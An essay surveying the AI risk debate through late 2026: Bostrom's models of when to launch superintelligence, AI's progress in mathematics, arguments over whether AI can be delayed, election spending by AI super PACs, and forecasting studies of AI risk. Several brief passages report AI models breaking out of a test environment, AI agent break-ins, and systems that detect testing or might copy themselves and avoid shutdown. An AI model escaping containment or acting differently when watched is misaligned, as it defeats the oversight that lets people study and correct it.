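In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added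 only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure, which alarmed many readers, follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a gamble. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a company that launched a superintelligence would decide for everybody, not just for itself as a patient does. A defender can answer that a ban would also decide for everybody, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a ban needs no justification, but it doesn't show that a handful of companies should make the choice.

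The choice between now and never is also artificial, and most of the paper asks how long to wait. Bostrom's basic model has a simple solution. If safety work keeps reducing the risk at a steady rate *r*, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one. A high death rate makes waiting expensive, so it raises the risk worth taking.

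Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*<sub>0</sub>, at 2.5 per cent, or one in forty, because people have forty years left on average. This treats a healthy 20-year-old as being as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old, and it more than triples the number of people who die during the first years of a delay. Using the actual death rate gives very different answers. The table assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

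| Risk if launched today | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 20 years |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, especially for the longest delay, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a faster rate. Even so, if the risk is 20 per cent, someone who cares only about people now alive and expects a superintelligence to give them 1,400 years each should be willing to wait much longer than Bostrom's figures suggest. If the risk is 5 per cent and falls this slowly, that person should launch at once, whichever death rate is used.

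The case for delay also depends on other assumptions. Discounting future years usually favours waiting, because most of the promised years of life are far away. Expecting life after the launch to be much better as well as longer favours launching sooner. So does giving priority to the worst off, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An old woman might still prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that they might prefer an earlier launch for her sake.

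In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. The risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the next year, compared with 5 or 10 per cent beforehand. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before putting the system into general use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

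He is probably right that researchers can learn things from a dangerous system that they can't learn from its weaker predecessors. But his advice to hurry depends on rates he has assumed rather than measured. The plan also requires the system to stay contained while people inspect it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. If a system can tell when researchers are testing it, they may learn less from studying it than he supposes.

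### What AI has delivered so far

These calculations mostly assume enormous benefits, especially for health. By late 2026, AI had delivered far more in mathematics than in medicine. That November, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematics papers had been resolved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

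In medicine, the progress has mostly been in research. In 2023, Jones could already cite AI that predicted the shapes of proteins, helped to find drugs and read medical images. These tools are valuable, but death rates have not yet changed in anything like the way the break-even calculation assumes. Medical treatments also take longer to test than formal proofs, which a computer can check. Bostrom doubts that even systems just short of human-level general ability would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

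Even if every cure takes ten years to test, getting the AI a year later means getting the cure a year later. Delaying AI would hold up cures by less than that only if something other than a shortage of ideas is limiting medicine, for example if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test. Amodei thinks talented researchers are the scarce resource in biology, and if he is right, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by almost a year.

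The achievements in mathematics are good evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, which makes both the medical promises and the danger more believable. As Jones says, AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could make people much better off. A techno-optimist who expects AI to be clever enough to end ageing soon can't easily claim that it will never be dangerous because it isn't clever enough.

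Much of AI's benefit may not require more powerful systems. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay on whether anyone can steer technology, predicts that self-driving cars will save millions of lives and warns that trade unions will delay them. If a car already drives more safely than people do, delaying it would lead to more deaths and do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Governments could speed up the use of such tools while slowing the development of more powerful general systems, and getting more out of existing AI would reduce what people lose during a pause.

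Jones and Bostrom also write as if everyone would share the gains. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has guessed there is a two-in-three chance that within 100 years wages will fall below what people need to survive. He and his colleagues expect most people to do well anyway, through taxes, investments and charity. If they are wrong, people who couldn't afford food would benefit little from a cure for ageing.

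### Whether anyone can delay it

These calculations matter only if someone can slow AI down. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and his co-founders argue that physics and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. They point out that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Societies with no contact also arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and his co-founders conclude that someone will build AI that replaces workers, because it will be more useful than AI that assists them.

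Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accuses Mechanize of treating technology as Calvin treated salvation, as settled in advance and nobody's fault. He replies that societies often fail to adopt useful inventions. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. *No True Scotland* adds the example of Cahokia, a powerful and complex society in North America that had no writing. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Mechanize wants to automate jobs and Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to help people keep them.

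These cases refute the strong claim that every society takes the same path. They are weaker evidence that people could hold back AI, because the Aztecs didn't know how useful carts could be and had no neighbours who used them, whereas AI companies know what their rivals are doing.

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They argue that countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them because those weapons have no substitute. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since whenever people hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say the technology wasn't important enough. The objection has some force, but the distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is still sensible. It explains why the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which had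 replacements, is a poor guide to a ban on AI.

The history of weapons gives less support than techno-optimists suppose to the claim that countries won't forgo a decisive technology. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapon was built, only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. Some of the countries that held back relied on an ally's weapons and others gave in to pressure, but they did forgo a decisive military technology. Biological weapons are a more discouraging case, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge programme. Countries that signed a treaty on AI would face the same temptation to cheat, though large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories.

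Drago's best example of steering technology is solar power, which Buterin also cites. Drago wants investors to support AI that assists people before it can compete, as happened with solar. But solar power succeeded because people made it cheaper, and they burned enormous amounts of coal in the meantime. The example shows that people can bring a good technology forward, which is easier than holding a dangerous one back.

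Despite its title, the Mechanize essay accepts that people can affect when full automation arrives, which is all that the argument about delay requires. Barnett and colleagues write that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", and that the real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. If the founders of Mechanize bring full automation forward by a year, they are responsible for the lives that year saves and for any risk it adds. *Water Above the Ocean* mostly agrees with their view of history but makes this same criticism. It adds that slowing down also does harm, because children who might have lived will die.

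Their evidence even suggests how a delay might work. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. If inventions follow so soon after the chips they need, limiting the chips should delay the inventions. Bostrom warns that this could backfire. Researchers might keep finding better methods during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when it ended. A pause might also push the work into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban that deprived people of the benefits.

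The belief that AI is inevitable can also help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who are sure AI will transform society feel pressure to get there first. A company that thinks its rivals will never stop has little reason to offer to stop, and its rivals can reason the same way about it.

How long a delay could last depends on who agrees to it. A company acting alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts the leaders' advantage at a few months at most. By the break-even calculation, a three-month pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise end all deaths on the day it launched. A ten-year delay would need an international agreement, and would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

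## How the dispute became a political contest

Only governments could impose a delay of more than a few months, so the argument over AI risk was likely to reach politics. In early 2023 it was mostly a dispute among researchers, philosophers and investors. By November 2026, groups on both sides had spent more than $70 million on elections to Congress.

### From open letters to the OpenAI crisis

The pause letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, as eNCA notes. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

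In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this statement, which committed them to nothing specific. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the fear as an obsession of outsiders. The signatures also aroused suspicion, because OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee two weeks earlier that the government should license powerful models. A week after the statement, Andreessen published his first essay, with its "Baptists and Bootleggers" argument.

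On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the board had left.

Many accelerationists blamed the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive on effective altruism, which had links to two of the directors. They thought that a handful of people with strange beliefs had nearly destroyed one of the world's most valuable start-ups. People concerned about AI risk mostly concluded that a company can't restrain itself. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out, because the investors and staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, wanted him back.

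The second reading has more support. eNCA describes the episode as a coup by safety-focused colleagues, but the directors who later explained themselves complained mainly that Altman had withheld information from them. The episode is therefore good evidence about who held power at OpenAI but poor evidence about what effective altruists would do with power. Either way, both sides had more reason to turn to governments. In December Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, announced that their firm would support candidates who favoured technology and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their other positions.

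### California's SB 1047

The first big fight over a law came in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

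Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Their best argument was that the threat of a lawsuit might stop companies from releasing open models at all, since developers can't control what strangers do with published weights. Wiener narrowed the bill in response, for example by requiring developers to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic, which had asked for changes, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

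The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and ignored how people used them, so it would cover a large model answering trivial questions but not a small one running a power grid. This objection is fair for everyday harms but weaker for the danger the bill's supporters had in mind, which comes from the most capable models whatever their official purpose. A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener that made the largest developers publish their safety practices.

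### David Sacks and the state laws

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, citing his policies on technology. After winning, Trump appointed David Sacks, another venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On his first day in office, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models.

Sacks wanted to stop the states from writing their own AI laws. He argued that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups far more than large companies, and that a product sold nationwide needs national rules. This is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one, so overriding the states would have left most of the field with no rules specific to AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many Republicans who distrusted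 technology companies had turned against the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. He had left his White House post by September 2026, but the dispute over state laws continued, and opinion on it doesn't split into two clear sides. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would also have overridden state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because the states would have lost so much.

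### The super PACs

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American committees may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started with around $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national rulebook, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna another $25 million, Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

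The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friends in both parties and punish enemies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to argue for tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's own gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First at $40 million. The company stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections, though a gift that covers a group's other work makes it easier to raise campaign money elsewhere.

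The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected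 a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time a senior colleague agreed in public. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here", and added that the company was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence. Accelerationists had long said that talk of extinction was a sales pitch or a bid for regulation. That explanation fits less well when a man gives up his job, or when an employee admits, weeks before his company sells shares to the public, that it has no plan. Even if both men were sincere, they could be wrong.

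Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon's post received 104 million views within a day. One person can account for several views, and many of those who saw the post may have scrolled past it.

### The November results

Public anger about AI was already growing for other reasons, mainly data centres and jobs. Sledge found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races for the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on that election, mostly in safe seats. The most that it and its allies spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

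A super PAC can report a high success rate by supporting likely winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, shows this with Fairshake, which claimed to have supported the winner in 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

White's tracker shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million on Congress, while another, which Gage uses, shows $72.3 million. Of that smaller total, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards. On those figures, the industry lost after its opponents outspent it, which suggests that money from AI companies does not all support the same side.

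The November results give little support to Brad Carson of Public First, who said after the election, "We showed our might." Gage names 13 candidates whom the two main networks supported. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had paid for their advertisements. In Florida the networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so party explains these results better than AI does.

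The same caution applies to two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which aim to make taking AI money a political liability. All 10 candidates they targeted lost, including Jon Husted in Ohio, whom both groups opposed. But most were Republicans, and the national swing could explain their losses. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is more interesting because the swing can't explain it, though many things could have decided a single race.

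The clearest result came from votes on data centres themselves, where the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Voters were choosing whether to have a huge building nearby, with its demands for electricity and water, and could vote against it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### Whether the public wants AI slower

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they favour slowing down AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent wanted to slow the development of AI and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The institute campaigns for regulation, but Gallup found a similar result in 2025 when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

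Neither question mentioned the possible downsides of delay, such as a treatment that might arrive later or a rival country that might get ahead, and support would probably fall if it did. Gallup's question also combined risks like extinction with ordinary worries about personal data. So the polls show that most Americans don't share the accelerationists' hurry, but not how long a delay they would accept or what they would give up for it.

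By 2026 the issue, which few candidates had mentioned four years earlier, had begun to affect votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction.

### An alliance against Anthropic

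On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center called the coalition of signers rare in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

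The signers include Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. They also include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Steven Pinker, whose book Danaher uses as his model of techno-optimism, and Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and effective altruism, also signed. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

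They could all sign because the wording lets them keep their disagreements. The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so Verdon can endorse the charge of hypocrisy without believing the warning. It also accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as rules that shut out start-ups and someone worried about extinction can read as rules that are too weak. Constantin reports that the Center itself accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center also charges that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which should trouble Soares far more than Verdon, who never wanted a pause. The 2023 statement attracted laboratory heads because it asked them for nothing specific, and this one attracted accelerationists for a similar reason, as it calls for neither a pause nor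 a law.

The alliance shows that sorting people by how fast they want AI to advance leaves out a question many people care about at least as much, which is who should control it. Accelerationists who distrust central power and safety researchers who distrust companies racing to build AI can both object to a firm that believes it should lead. Their alliance is no sign that they have moved closer on AI risk. The older division into two camps places Anthropic among those worried about AI risk, but many of its fiercest critics are worried too.

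*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides. Gage counts six factions: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, populists on the left, populists in Trump's movement, and pragmatists who work on the text of bills. Left-wing and right-wing populists joined forces against data centres but disagreed about most other things. The two biggest super PAC networks can still fairly be described as two camps, because a fight over one federal law pushes people to support or oppose it.

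One weakness of the statement is that singling out Anthropic could lead readers to think its rivals are safer, which Soares certainly doesn't believe. The signers respond that only Anthropic markets itself as the safe choice. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the sale still raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and by then the statement had over 1,000 signatures.

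### Who has money at stake

Each side accuses the other of being motivated by money, and people on both sides have money at stake. The amounts are partly public, but how far they affect anyone's judgement is a separate question.

| Person or organisation | Financial interest |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their firm owns stakes in many AI companies |
| Microsoft | About 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025 |
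| OpenAI's staff | Sold $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025 |
| Jensen Huang | About 3.5 per cent of Nvidia, worth well over $100 billion in late 2025 |
| David Sacks | At least 449 holdings with ties to AI in late 2025, by a New York Times count that he disputed |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Shares in a company valued at $1.5 trillion |
| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, then valued at about $665 million |
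| Safety researchers | Grants, including $40 million that the charity Open Philanthropy offered for technical work in 2025 |

The sums on the industry's side are much larger. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered to a whole field is less than 1/3,000 of the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. But a small grant can matter a great deal to the people who depend on it, and an organisation that exists to study a danger would struggle to raise money if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

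The interests involved are also more mixed than the accusers claim. Anthropic pays for campaigns to regulate AI and earns its money by selling AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has funded much safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Some signers of the November statement, including Wolf and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, have built businesses that compete with Anthropic or depend on open models.

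During the fight over SB 1047, opponents pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the bill. He gave up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to give up theirs, which a venture capitalist could not have done without leaving the profession.

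## Whether argument and evidence change minds about AI risk

People with little money at stake also disagree about AI risk, so financial interest can't explain the whole dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has twice paid people with opposing views to argue carefully with each other. Both times, their views were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

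### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

Forecasting contests normally pay whoever turns out to be right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that this works badly for existential risk because the answers come too slowly. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. So the tournament's organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

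Participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear war and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI.

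*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words but hardly changed one another's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), think this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically. They suspect that people instead look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

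The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because somebody who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and frightening ones for later decades. Misjudging what other people think is stronger evidence. But the explanation applies to both sides, since a superforecaster who says 0.38 per cent is just as safe from being proved wrong before 2100.

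Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested the simpler explanation that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also answering a dozen other questions. Another critic hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next experiment partly to test these complaints.

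### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The journal Risk Analysis published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of this second group were AI safety researchers or others who knew the subject well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

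The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The sceptics could also question AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
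| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

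The debate caused little of even the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics, 2 per cent, was still below the lowest among the concerned, 2.4 per cent.

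Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one important gap. The sceptics' description of the concerned view left out an argument that the concerned group listed among its best, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

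Teshi, a concerned participant (all names are aliases), thought that sceptics often listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned listed what must go right for it to survive. If there are four such steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, the sceptics' method gives a risk of about 6 per cent and the concerned group's method gives about 94 per cent. Carlsmith also multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so the method isn't unique to sceptics. Anyone who uses either method should check whether failure at one step settles the outcome.

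The result is weaker evidence about people who haven't made up their minds, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already stayed sceptical through a four-month tournament. Such stubbornness isn't limited to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

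### Questions that could narrow the gap

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's overall view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

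A good crux has to be informative and reasonably likely. For example, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25 per cent chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it happened.

The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic, Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant, Yael, who put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22 per cent and Yael's to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4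 per cent. They thought the second result more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5 per cent of its size.

Answering the best question the participants found would leave about 95 per cent of the disagreement in place. But Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each event separately, and several surprises together might have a larger effect. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 bear on only part of METR's question, which also requires that agents be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

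Another question on the list was whether AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The set included the Riemann hypothesis, so the answer is now yes. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent. Neither group thought the result would change their estimate of the risk much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 per cent if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20 per cent if it did and 23.75 per cent if it didn't.

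These were ten-minute guesses, and people aren't very good at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some then lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. The events of 2026 may change participants' minds more than they expected.

Concerned participants and sceptics each said they would learn most by 2030 from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign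 of new evidence than follow it out of loyalty. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the forecasts can't show which is right.

### Agreement about the distant future

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, and they gave similar chances of something terrible happening within a thousand years. They mostly disagreed about when it might happen. The concerned group put the total chance at 40 per cent, with 35 percentage points of that falling before 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 7.6 per cent before 2100, with another 12 percentage points in the following century and 20 after that.

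The sceptics expected a long wait because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that governments or companies might choose not to use the most powerful systems. They also thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and saw no good reason to expect that an AI would want to.

Rosenberg and colleagues are right that this makes the sceptics look much less complacent than the 0.12 per cent figure does. But the agreement arises partly because the question counted a miserable population as well as an extinct one. The difference in timing also matters a great deal in practice. If the main danger is centuries away, people have time to study it, and most of what they do about AI now will be out of date before it arrives.

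### What the forecasters got right by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a chance of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

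The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but they overestimated progress in climate technology by more. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI don't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

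The institute also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter weren't noticeably more or less worried than the others, so neither side can appeal to its overall record. Superforecasters do have a particular reason to be humble about AI, because they were wrong about how fast it would progress. But most of the 2023 sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, so its faster arrival weakens their confidence that there is plenty of time, and does less to weaken their doubts about the goals such systems would have.

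### Whether knowing more makes people worry more

AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while LeCun puts it near zero. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 experts and found that many knew a lot about machine learning but little about the ideas behind AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, for example. The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned.

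Field thinks unfamiliarity with the arguments affects how experts judge the risk. It probably does for some, since people can't weigh an argument they have never heard. But experts' views of the risk could also affect how familiar they become with the arguments, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first few pages silly stop reading. The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether familiarity changes minds, because its sceptics studied the case for AI risk at length and hardly changed their views.

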